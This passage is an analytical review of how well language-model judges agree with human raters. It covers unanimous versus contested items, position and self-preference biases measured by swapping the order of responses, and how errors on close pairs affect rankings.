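GPT-4 did better on unanimous verdicts overall, but the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, and the order is reversed for Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Sonnet's totals were 73% and 56%. On the 26 unanimous comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, Sonnet chose GPT-3.5 every time and was right on 24, a score a judge could get without reading the answers by always choosing GPT-3.5.

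### What another person would have scored

The researchers sorted the items by the share of people who chose the most common label, and the human figures of 0.60, 0.80 and, on unanimous items, 1.00 are simply those shares. The 0.60 and 0.80 are higher than the rate at which two people agree with each other. When four of five people choose the same label, six of the ten possible pairs of people agree, and when three do, at most four of the ten agree.

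Selecting unanimous items makes people look more reliable than they are. Suppose three raters each pick the better response with probability 0.8 on every pair. All three will agree on 52% of pairs, even though those pairs are no easier than the rest. An equally accurate fourth rater would match their unanimous verdict only 79% of the time, and would seem to fall 21 points short of the first three raters' 100% agreement on those pairs.

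Elangovan and colleagues also compare the judge with "another human annotator", but this probably does not answer the objection, because that annotator's labels seem to come from the same votes that the researchers used to sort the items. On the unanimous MT-Bench comparisons, both judges' agreement with this annotator equals their agreement with the majority for every pair of models. An annotator whose votes had not helped make the verdicts unanimous would almost certainly have dissented at least once in 51 comparisons.

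The published percentages allow a fairer comparison. If one of the five MNLI labels is set aside at random, the other four all agree on every unanimous item, and on a 4–1 item one time in five, when the label set aside is the dissenting one. The four therefore agree on 58% + 5% = 63% of items. The fifth person agrees with them on 58/63, or 92%, of those items. The judge matches the same four people 88% of the time, so its deficit is 4 points instead of 11.

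The same calculation works for other data in the paper, including SNLI, which is similar to MNLI, and QAGS. In QAGS, three people said whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

| Data | Judge | Judge matches a unanimous verdict | Person set aside matches the others when they agree | Judge matches the others when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 92% | 88% |
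| SNLI | Claude 3 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 80% |
| QAGS | Llama 3 70B | 94% | 85% | 91% |
| MT-Bench, three pairs of models | GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 75% |

(The MT-Bench row treats every comparison as having three votes, although some had more.)

On QAGS the judge matched the other annotators more often than a person did, and on MT-Bench the difference is too small to tell GPT-4 from a person. The judge did much worse than a person only on SNLI, where it trailed by 11 points.

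This method also shows how much of the fall in agreement a human rater would share. When the other four MNLI annotators split 3–1, the fifth annotator matches their majority 76% of the time and the judge 74%. That is 16 points lower for the annotator and 14 points lower for the judge than when the four agree. On SNLI, the annotator falls from 91% to 79% and the judge from 80% to 73%. The judge trails the annotator by more on the clear SNLI items, as Elangovan and colleagues argue, but the annotator's agreement falls further.

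Some of the judges' errors on unanimous items may arise because people follow a convention that the judge doesn't. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes two women embracing and the second describes men fighting outside a deli. All five people called this a contradiction, presumably because they assumed that both sentences described the same scene. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly answered that the second sentence could be either true or false, which is defensible because its instructions reserved "contradiction" for sentences that are logically false given the first. Such a convention doesn't explain other errors, such as the same model's failure to accept that three women walking past a building are travelling on foot.

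MNLI and SNLI items are also not pairs of competing responses. People may disagree about them because a sentence is ambiguous, so these results are only indirect evidence about close pairs.

### Judges that do badly where people agree

With enough raters per item, the selection problem almost disappears. DICES has 350 conversations, and between 100 and 150 people rated the safety of each one. Elangovan and colleagues compared the most common human label with that of Llama 3 70B:

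| Share of people choosing the most common label | Conversations | Average share | Judge matches the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | 79 | 86% | 34% |
| 60% to 80% | 170 | 71% | 39% |
| 40% to 60% | 101 | 53% | 43% |

One more rater would barely change the figures for people, so the judge's 52-point deficit in the top row is real. The judge also did slightly better as people became more divided. On the clearest conversations, its alpha with the majority was −0.41, which is well below chance and lower than random errors would produce. Its repeated answers were also very consistent, so it seems to have applied a different standard of safety from most raters. This is the strongest support in the paper for the claim that human consensus exposes judge error, though it comes from one judge and one task.

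A judge can also agree less with humans on clear items because of how it uses a rating scale. In SummEval, three experts rated summaries from 1 to 5, and they agreed most at the two ends of the scale. Mistral Large 2 never gave a summary 1 for coherence and almost never gave 5, although the experts' median rating was 5 for over 24% of summaries. Its alpha with the experts' median was 0.35 on unanimous items and 0.55 on the most contested. Its rank correlation was slightly higher on the unanimous items, at 0.62 against 0.57, so much of its apparent weakness there came from the scores it chose, not from how it ordered the summaries.

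Results from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also depend heavily on the scale. Five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The judge did better where people agreed more. On items where only two people chose the winning label, the judge scored 0.34 on a multi-point scale but about 0.76 with only two options. Much of the apparent disagreement on a fine scale may be between neighbouring ratings.

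*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes two AI judges that agreed poorly with people, even though the people agreed almost perfectly with one another. Nine people scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, and the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967. The judges, two small models called Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human score.

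These correlations convert to rough agreement rates if the scores follow a bell curve. Two people would then order two randomly chosen responses the same way about 92% of the time, while a judge and the human average would agree only 59% to 61% of the time. Disagreement among people can explain almost none of that difference.

The judges were also consistent. Llama gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of responses, and Qwen to 92.3%. Llama's scores were on average 23 points too high, but a uniform increase would not lower a correlation, so Llama must also have ranked the responses differently from people. Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68, and poorly on writing, with 0.16 and 0.13.

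The correlation between humans is unusually high for open-ended writing and reasoning tasks. One possible reason is that the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If most of its answers were plainly bad and a few were good, people would agree easily, and the judges would have failed on mostly clear cases. The study has no results by the size of the quality gap, and it is weak evidence about stronger judges.

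### Arguments that divide people

People agreed far less in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026). Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues used a language model to write arguments for banning single-use plastics, then asked 288 people to choose the more persuasive argument in each of ten pairs, without ties. Each of the 50 pairs received about 58 votes. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time, while the judge, GPT-5-mini, matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs.

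Those two figures measure different things. The majority contained 65.2% of the votes on average, so a typical person matched it 65.2% of the time. The judge matched it about 7 points more often, with a margin of error of about 12 points because there are only 50 pairs.

With p = 0.652 and q = 0.72, the formula for judge-human agreement gives 57% for GPT-5-mini's agreement with a single voter. The true figure may be slightly higher, since Bamberger and colleagues found that the judge matched the majority more often when people agreed more. GPT-5-mini therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another (56.0%), and its agreement was about 8 points below the ceiling. Most of its disagreement with individual voters was unavoidable for any judge that gives everyone the same verdict.

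The study also compares the judge with one person at a time, checking which of them agrees better with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of comparisons. Ties inflate this figure, because they count in the judge's favour and occur whenever the judge and the person choose the same argument. By the same rule, another person would score about 78% and a coin toss about 67%.

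Low human agreement weakens this kind of test in general. Omar and colleagues found that a random model starts to pass their related test when human agreement falls below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The alpha for the persuasive arguments was 0.118.

Bamberger and colleagues also sorted the pairs by how far apart GPT-5-mini's own earlier comparisons had placed the two arguments:

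| Gap according to the judge | Pairs | Two people agree | Judge matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17 | 58% | 71% |
| Medium | 17 | 52% | 71% |
| Large | 16 | 58% | 75% |

People agreed with one another no more often on pairs that the judge scored far apart than on pairs it scored close together. The groups are small, but using the judge's scores to define close pairs here would not have identified the pairs people disagreed on.

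### Why people split

A contested pair need not contain two similar responses. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favoured different responses, with at least one strong preference, in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Length was the most common, as noted earlier, and these were some of the others:

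| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable meaning | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors or invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about them. When three of them independently classified 50 pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. Even so, errors appear in at most a quarter of the pairs. Annotators also disagreed about some errors because one person missed a mistake or thought it less serious.

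Zhang and colleagues then checked how often an AI judge named a winner instead of calling a tie:

| Annotators' votes | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Favour different responses | 73.8% | 57.3% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people were split as when they agreed. It called a tie much more often on pairs that people also called ties, so it could tell many evenly matched responses from unequal ones. But it did not recognize when people would value the difference between responses in opposite ways. This contrast between split and tied pairs is weaker on HelpSteer2.

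Grouping pairs by how much people agree puts evenly matched pairs together with divisive ones. On divisive pairs, a judge that consistently takes one side will disagree with everyone on the other. When people were split on MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

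Zhang and colleagues suggest removing such divisive prompts from benchmarks. They trained a model to find them in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and read the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Removing these prompts would stop the benchmark from penalising models for following their developer's policy on refusals. It would also raise the judge's measured agreement with people without improving its verdicts.

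Reward models also detect disagreement poorly. A reward model's scores for two responses should be closer together when people are divided over which is better. Six standard models were tested on MultiPref or HelpSteer2 with one strongly divisive pair and one on which people agreed. Choosing the pair with the smaller score gap identified the divisive one slightly less than half the time, no better than chance. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as its average did better, at up to 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, but that is still too low to replace collecting several votes.

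### Separating the judge's leanings from human disagreement

Bridge, the model described earlier in which people and the judge respond to the same hidden preference score, can be used to look for judge error in data with only one vote per pair. To fit it, Maia Polo and colleagues first estimate how likely the judge is to give each verdict, either from the probabilities it assigns to its answers or by asking it 50 times. They then convert those probabilities into a single score for the judge and use it, along with features of the responses, to predict the human votes. If people choose longer responses more often than the judge's score predicts, the judge undervalues length relative to people.

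The table shows the results for two of the six judges on a sample of 5,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A negative number means that people valued the feature more than the judge did, and a positive number means that the judge valued it more.

| Feature | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −1.02 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −0.64 |
| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.50 |

All six judges differed from people in the same direction on all three features. The result for length contradicts the common view that AI judges favor long answers too strongly. A judge may favor long answers and still do so less than Arena users. The sizes of these differences are not comparable between judges, because each judge has its own scale.

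These differences were statistically significant overall but not among technical queries. Judges and people may differ mainly on subjective questions, or there may have been too few technical queries to detect a difference.

The features also seem to account for only part of the problem. Most of Bridge's improvement in predicting human votes came from rescaling the judges' scores, without using any features. Adding the features could improve the predictions further, but by less. Rescaling mainly corrects how confident a judge is, and can't correct a wrong prediction about which of two responses people will prefer.

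Bridge also can't detect every kind of judge error, because it reconstructs the human preference score from the judge's own score and the chosen features. If a judge overlooks a factual mistake and no feature records it, the reconstructed score won't reflect it either. The votes of people who noticed the mistake will then look like ordinary human disagreement. Several votes on the same pair would show that most people had noticed it.

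## Tests of the judge against itself on close pairs

Collecting several votes on every pair is expensive, but researchers can find some of a judge's errors without any votes. They can show the judge the same two responses in the opposite order, ask it the same question again, or give it pairs of equal measured quality.

The order of two responses doesn't affect their quality. If a judge changes its preference when the order is swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, whatever people think of the pair, unless the responses are equally good. In that case, a judge that can call a tie should have called one.

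When a judge reverses its verdict after the responses swap places, any voter who picked a winner matches exactly one of the two verdicts, so agreement on that pair averages 50% over the two orders. Like any other error, such a reversal lowers agreement only slightly when people are divided, so swapping the order can reveal failures on close pairs that hardly change a judge's agreement with people.

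### Chance or position

A verdict can flip because the judge is partly guessing or because it favours one position. To tell these apart, the researcher has to repeat the question in the same order as well as swap it. Suppose the judge must choose between responses X and Y. It picks X with probability u when X comes first and v when X comes second. Two runs in the same order disagree with probability 2u(1 − u) or 2v(1 − v), and one run in each order disagrees with probability u(1 − v) + v(1 − u). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

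disagreement after a swap − disagreement on repeating = (u − v)²

The right-hand side is zero if position makes no difference.

| Judge | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Two runs in the same order disagree | Runs in opposite orders disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Leans towards X and towards first place | 80% | 40% | 40% | 56% |

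Repeating the comparison helps only with the third judge, and only if the responses are shown in both orders. Across the two orders, that judge picks X 60% of the time, so enough runs will show that it prefers X. If X were always shown second, the majority of runs would pick Y.

### Swap tests since 2023

Zheng and colleagues created very close pairs in 2023 by having GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders.

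| Judge | Consistent | Favoured first place | Favoured second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 50% | 1% |
| Claude-v1 | 24% | 75% | 0% |

GPT-4 favoured the answer shown first on 24 pairs and the one shown second on 4. If its flips were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about once in 5,000 tests, so position caused most of them. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs, but on only 11% after the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, so it was partly responding to the labels. All three judges called a tie when the two answers were identical, but the answers in these pairs were only similar, and Zheng and colleagues note that even people sometimes could not tell them apart.

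Small judges still do badly on such tests. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. A judge that picked at random among X, Y and a tie would be inconsistent on only two thirds of pairs, so Llama must have favoured the response in one position.

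Norman and colleagues tested 17 judges at minimum temperature, both repeating each comparison and swapping the order of the two responses. On average, the verdict changed with the order on 9.9% of MT-Bench pairs. The table gives an estimate of how often two runs in the same order disagreed, based on how often single runs differed from the judge's majority verdict.

| Judge on MT-Bench | Verdict changes on repeating (estimate) | Verdict changes after a swap |
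|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 1% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 12.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 3.8% |

Qwen and MiniMax change their verdicts about equally often when the two responses are swapped, but for different reasons. Nearly all of Qwen's changes come from position, while more than half of MiniMax's would probably have happened without a swap. Opus changes its verdict no more often after a swap than on a repeat in the same order, so position seems to have had little effect on it.

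Norman and colleagues also report a position-bias score, which measures how far the first response's win rate is from 50%. Qwen's score is 0.192, or 19.2 points. Flips on 18.9% of pairs could move that win rate by at most 9.5 points. Something else, perhaps ties, must also contribute to the score, so the flip rates are safer evidence.

On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs with objectively correct labels, the average flip rate rose to 17.3%, and GPT-4o-mini's tripled to 38%. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on about 2% of pairs, less than on MT-Bench. A judge that can work out which answer is correct has a clear choice, however similar the two answers look, but a weaker judge may have only their position to base its choice on.

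### Flips and the quality gap

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined whether flips become more common as the quality gap narrows. Their 15 judges compared 30 models' answers to the MT-Bench questions with Vicuna-13B's, seeing each pair in both orders. In a second experiment, the judges compared ten models' work on software-development tasks with a human's.

For each model and type of task, Shi and colleagues calculated a win rate from the judge's own verdicts. A model got full credit for winning in both orders and half credit for a tie or an inconsistent pair of verdicts. They defined the answer quality gap as the distance between this win rate and 50%. Consistency plotted against the win rate formed a parabola, lowest where the model and its opponent won about equally often and rising towards both ends. The shape was the same for every judge, although individual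 points were widely scattered.

Part of this curve follows from arithmetic. If w is the share of consistent wins and l the share of consistent losses, the gap is half the difference between w and l. Consistency is at least w + l, so it is always at least twice the gap. Any judge must therefore be at least 80% consistent at a gap of 0.4 and 100% consistent at 0.5. Chance flips also move the win rate towards 50%. Each type of MT-Bench task has ten questions, and a judge that flips on four of them cannot have a gap above 0.3.

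The bottom of the parabola, where the two models are evenly matched, is more informative because a judge doesn't have to flip there. The models' answers to a question can still differ in quality, and a good judge would then be consistent. The judges flipped most on these pairs of models, which supports the claim that close pairs are harder. Measuring the gap from human votes would show how strong the effect is.

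Shi and colleagues also asked judges a sample of questions three times and found that most gave their most common verdict at least 85% of the time. They conclude that position bias is not random variation. A judge guessing between two responses would score 75%, so 85% is not far above chance, but the conclusion holds for the more stable judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 97% on MT-Bench, so two runs disagreed about 6% of the time, but it was inconsistent on 38% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped.

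The favoured position depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no overall preference for either position on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second response on the software tasks, where GPT-4 leaned towards the first. A correction for position bias developed on one kind of task may therefore make verdicts worse on another.

*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj, 2025) uses "consistency" in a different sense, to mean how reliably a judge favours the same model from one question to the next. None of the 24 judges did so reliably when the two models had similar Arena ratings. A perfect judge would also divide its verdicts between two evenly matched models, so this result is not a sign of failure.

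### Fifty runs on each pair

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated the question many more times, on pairs chosen to be close. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions. Two judges compared each pair of answers 50 times, in random order and at the default level of randomness. They also scored each answer separately 50 times.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two answers' mean scores, out of 10 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
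| Runs that departed from the judge's most common verdict, average | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| The same, median question | 4% | 6% |
| The same, least stable question | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with the same verdict in all 50 runs | 8 | 10 |

Most of these verdicts were far more consistent than a coin toss. The instability was concentrated in eight questions per judge, on which more than a fifth of runs differed from the usual verdict. The 56% figure is possible only with three verdicts, so the judges must have been able to call ties, although the paper describes their choices as forced. Because the order of the responses varied from run to run, the figures reflect both chance and the effect of position.

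Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of the 29 questions and treats this as a preference for the first position. The stable verdicts make that interpretation doubtful. If A meant whichever answer came first, a judge that returned A in all 50 randomly ordered runs would have had to ignore the content of the answers. But GPT-4o-mini flipped its verdict on only 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs in the test by Norman and colleagues, so A more likely refers to the same answer in every run. The result on the 21 questions would then reflect a preference for the answers themselves rather than their position.

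Yagubyan mainly argues that pairwise comparison can turn a weak or non-existent preference into a verdict. This probably happened on the unstable questions. On the stable ones, the scores may have been too coarse, since both answers averaged more than 9 out of 10. A stable verdict could also come from a stable bias, which repeated runs would not reveal. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but this only identifies the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

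### Judges that rarely call a tie

A judge may name a winner even when its instructions allow a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* instructed GPT-4.1 to call a tie if two responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Its tie rate, mentioned earlier, was still only 4.25% over 5,103 single-turn battles between search-assisted models. Voters called 20.5% of these battles ties and rejected both responses in another 11.4%. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 named a winner in about nine out of ten battles where voters had not.

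The same study tried a simpler method. It counted the relevant facts, or "nuggets", in each response and called a tie when the two scores were within 0.07 of each other. On the 3,475 battles that had a human winner, the two methods compare as follows:

| | GPT-4.1 | Nugget score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the voter's choice | 2,298 | 1,862 |
| Picks the other response | 1,102 | 817 |
| Calls a tie | 75 | 796 |
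| **Agreement when it picks a winner** | 68% | 70% |

GPT-4.1 contradicted voters more often mainly because it almost never abstained. When both methods committed themselves, they were about equally accurate.

A forced choice hides this kind of indifference. Suppose a judge sees no difference in 40 of 100 pairs but must still name a winner. The results will list 100 preferences, though the judge had only 60. If the judge picks the first response in the other 40 pairs, and one model always comes first, that model gains 40 undeserved wins. Randomising the order spreads these wins over both models, but the individual verdicts are still arbitrary.

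Asking in both orders identifies the 40 pairs, because the judge flips on them. Suppose it matches the voter on 45 of the other 60. Its agreement then depends on what the researcher does with the flips:

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One order, chosen at random | 65% |
| Both orders, flips dropped | 75% |
| Both orders, half credit for flips | 65% |
| Both orders, flips counted as misses | 45% |

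Giving half credit for a flip always produces the same result as using a single random order, because a flipped verdict matches the voter in only one of the two orders. Yu and colleagues' earlier figures for the Qwen judge fit this rule to within half a point. The rise to 75% comes from leaving out the close pairs, and combining the two orders with half credit doesn't improve the judge's choices on them.

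### A bias that swapping cannot detect

Swapping the order of two responses shows whether a judge favors a position, but not whether it favors something in the responses themselves. For example, a judge might score quality perfectly on a ten-point scale, except that it always adds half a point to one of the two responses.

| True quality gap | Half a point for whichever response comes first | Half a point for the worse response |
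|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Right in both orders | Right in both orders |
| 1 point | Right in both orders | Right in both orders |
| 0.3 points | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |

The position bias decides the verdict on every pair with a gap under half a point, and on no others. If the gaps in a dataset are spread evenly between 0 and 5 points, the bias causes flips on 10% of pairs. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 point, as they might be between two strong models, it causes flips on half. The judge in the last column never flips. Its extra half point might go to the longer response, or to one that the judge wrote.

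Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for the second kind of favouritism in pairs of nearly equal quality. (This is a different team from the one behind *JudgmentBench*.) Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times.

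The researchers subtracted a baseline measured on pairs in which other models had written both answers. One answer in each pair served as the target, and the baseline is how often the judge chose it in both presentation orders. A separate test measured accuracy on clear pairs, defined as those with scores at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Chooses its own answer | Baseline | Difference (points) | Accuracy on clear pairs |
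|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |

The difference was statistically significant for 17 of the 20 models. Eight of them favoured their own answers and nine favoured other models' answers, so an average self-preference figure like Arena's may hide biases in opposite directions. LongCat had a large bias but high accuracy on clear pairs, as expected from the half-point example.

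Llama's result shows how a poor judge can look impartial. The target is equally likely to be either answer, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. That share was only about 1% for Llama, compared with 50% for a judge that guessed. Llama most likely picked by position on almost every pair, which left its own answers no chance to win in both orders.

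The baseline probably does not remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, though Yang and colleagues argue that it removes these too. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will choose its own more often, but the baseline will stay at half of the judge's consistency because other models wrote both answers in the baseline pairs. LongCat's 30.7 points could therefore reflect a preference for a style that LongCat also writes in. A better control would be how often the other 19 judges choose LongCat's answer in the same pairs.

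Some of the pairs were probably unequal, too, so LongCat may sometimes have chosen its own answer because it was better. The two scorers differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the threshold for treating two answers as equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, groupings by three human experts matched the scores on which pairs were equal 79.8% of the time.

When Yang and colleagues included pairs with wider score gaps, LongCat's bias toward its own answers fell from 33.6 points for identical scores to 26.6 for scores that differed by up to 0.75. The wider set still includes the closest pairs, so the bias on the added pairs was probably smaller than 26.6. Claude's bias against its own answers changed little, from −21.4 to −19.6. Both results cover only gaps well below a clear difference in quality. The accuracy test doesn't show the bias on clearer pairs either,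 because it did not isolate pairs that included the judge's own answer.

Asking judges to compare responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority verdict, reduced the bias of four self-favouring models by 31.5% on average. Most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that always chose the longer response would get a perfect score on every swap and repetition test. Zheng and colleagues found that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but they kept the original prompt for their main experiments, partly because greater consistency might not mean greater accuracy.

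The results from Norman and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many errors a swap test misses. A judge that flips matches the correct label in one of the two orders, so a flip rate of f can lower agreement by at most f/2. On JudgeBench, Qwen 3 8B matched the correct label on 64.5% of pairs and flipped on 36.7%. Flips can account for about 18 of the 35.5 points by which it fell short of full agreement, so Qwen must have chosen the wrong answer in both orders on roughly 17% of pairs.

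MT-Bench has human votes instead of correct answers, so the same calculation is less informative about error. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 84.8% of the votes, and its flips explain at most 2 of the 15 points of disagreement. The rest could come from disagreement among voters or from mistakes that Opus makes in both orders. Qwen flipped five times as often as Opus, which could have lowered its agreement by 7.5 points if voters had been unanimous on those pairs, but its agreement was only 3.8 points lower than Opus's. This is probably because many of its flips were on pairs where voters also disagreed, so either verdict matched a good share of the votes.

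## What errors on close pairs cost in ranking and in selection

The harm done by a judge's errors on close pairs depends on how the verdicts are used. Developers use them to rank texts or models, which combines many verdicts, and to select one response to a prompt, which may depend on a single verdict. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Measures that count every pair equally, such as overall agreement or the flip rate, can therefore make a good judge look poor.

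### Why a ranking can survive errors on close pairs

Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts on a pair differ by the margin d. The expected verdict is 1.2 times as likely as the opposite one at d = 0.2, and 20 times as likely at d = 3. A reversed verdict is therefore ordinary noise on the close pair but strong evidence that the judge is wrong on the clear pair.

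This measures how surprising an error is, not how much harm it does. A reversed verdict moves one win from one text to the other. When every text is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them by their number of wins, so an error on a close pair changes the totals as much as an error on a clear pair.

The difference comes from how errors add up. Brocai and Becker point out that errors on clear pairs tend to push a text's score in one direction. Suppose that A is the best of four texts, followed by B, C and D, and that two judges compare each pair once. Each judge gets three of the six pairs wrong:

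| Text | Wins if every verdict is right | Wins if the judge reverses A–B, B–C and C–D | Wins if the judge reverses A–C, B–D and A–D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In this example, four texts run from A, the best, to D, the worst, and are ranked by how many comparisons they win. A judge that gets only the neighbouring pairs wrong still places A and B above C and D, while a judge that gets only the other pairs wrong places them below. B wrongly beats A but wrongly loses to C, so the first judge's errors on B cancel. Errors against much weaker texts can only take wins away from a strong text.

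Errors on close pairs cancel less well at the top of the ranking. The best text, A, has no stronger neighbour to beat by mistake, so nothing offsets its mistaken loss to the second-best text, B, and the two tie on wins. A judge that makes such errors can therefore get the overall order roughly right and still fail to identify the best text.

Brocai and Becker tested the argument in a simulation. They drew the strengths of the texts from a bell curve and generated human votes with Bradley-Terry probabilities. They created judges that all matched exactly 60% of the votes but disagreed with them at different margins. The more a judge's disagreements fell on clear pairs, the less its ranking resembled the true one.

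A judge in this simulation can do worse than chance on the closest pairs, disagreeing with most of the votes. The differences between rankings were smaller in a variant where judges tossed a coin on close pairs. A coin toss disagrees with half of the votes, so if half of the pairs are close, they account for only 25 of the 40 points of disagreement, and the other 15 must fall on pairs with wider quality gaps. The differences also shrank when the judges agreed with more of the votes, because all the rankings then came close to the best achievable, so the placement of errors matters most for judges that often disagree with people.

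### Six judges and two sets of texts

Brocai and Becker also ran an experiment on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 student essays that people had scored from 1 to 6. Six small judges compared pairs of texts in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge gave the same verdict both times, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest human-rated gap and the quarter with the largest. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

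| Judge | School texts: closest | School texts: widest | School texts: ranking | Essays: closest | Essays: widest | Essays: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.691 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.825 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.674 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.755 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.788 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.690 |
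| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.676 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.668 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.830 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.735 |

Every judge flipped its verdict more often on the closest pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini flipped more often than GPT-5.4-nano on close pairs but less often on clear ones, and it produced the better ranking. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all school-text pairs, and on the rest it chose whichever text came first. Its ranking was still nearly as good as nano's, because flips count as ties and the verdicts it kept were informative enough.

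Across the 12 combinations of judge and collection, consistency on the quarter of pairs with the widest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the quarter with the narrowest gaps, the correlation was 0.25, which is not statistically significant.

Most of that contrast comes from the school texts. When the correlations are calculated for each collection from the published figures, those for the school texts are 0.81 for the widest quarter and 0.03 for the closest. For the essays they are 0.99 and 0.83, so consistency on close essay pairs also predicted ranking accuracy. Six judges are too few to say whether the two collections really differ. The essay scores are whole numbers, which leaves 28% of pairs tied and makes the gaps less precise.

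The 0.90 is also not clear evidence that flips on wide pairs cause bad rankings. If a judge values different things than people do, it will rate some pairs as close that people place far apart, and it will flip on them. Low consistency on those pairs may then be a symptom of a ranking that already differs from the human one. Brocai and Becker interpret the flips on wide pairs as this kind of disagreement. The experiment also measured consistency, not agreement with people on each pair, so their claim about agreement rests on the simulation.

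All the texts come from education, and the judges are small models. Brocai and Becker say they knew of no suitable data for chatbot responses. They concede that close pairs will matter more as judges improve and leaderboards compare models of nearly equal strength.

### When all the candidates are close

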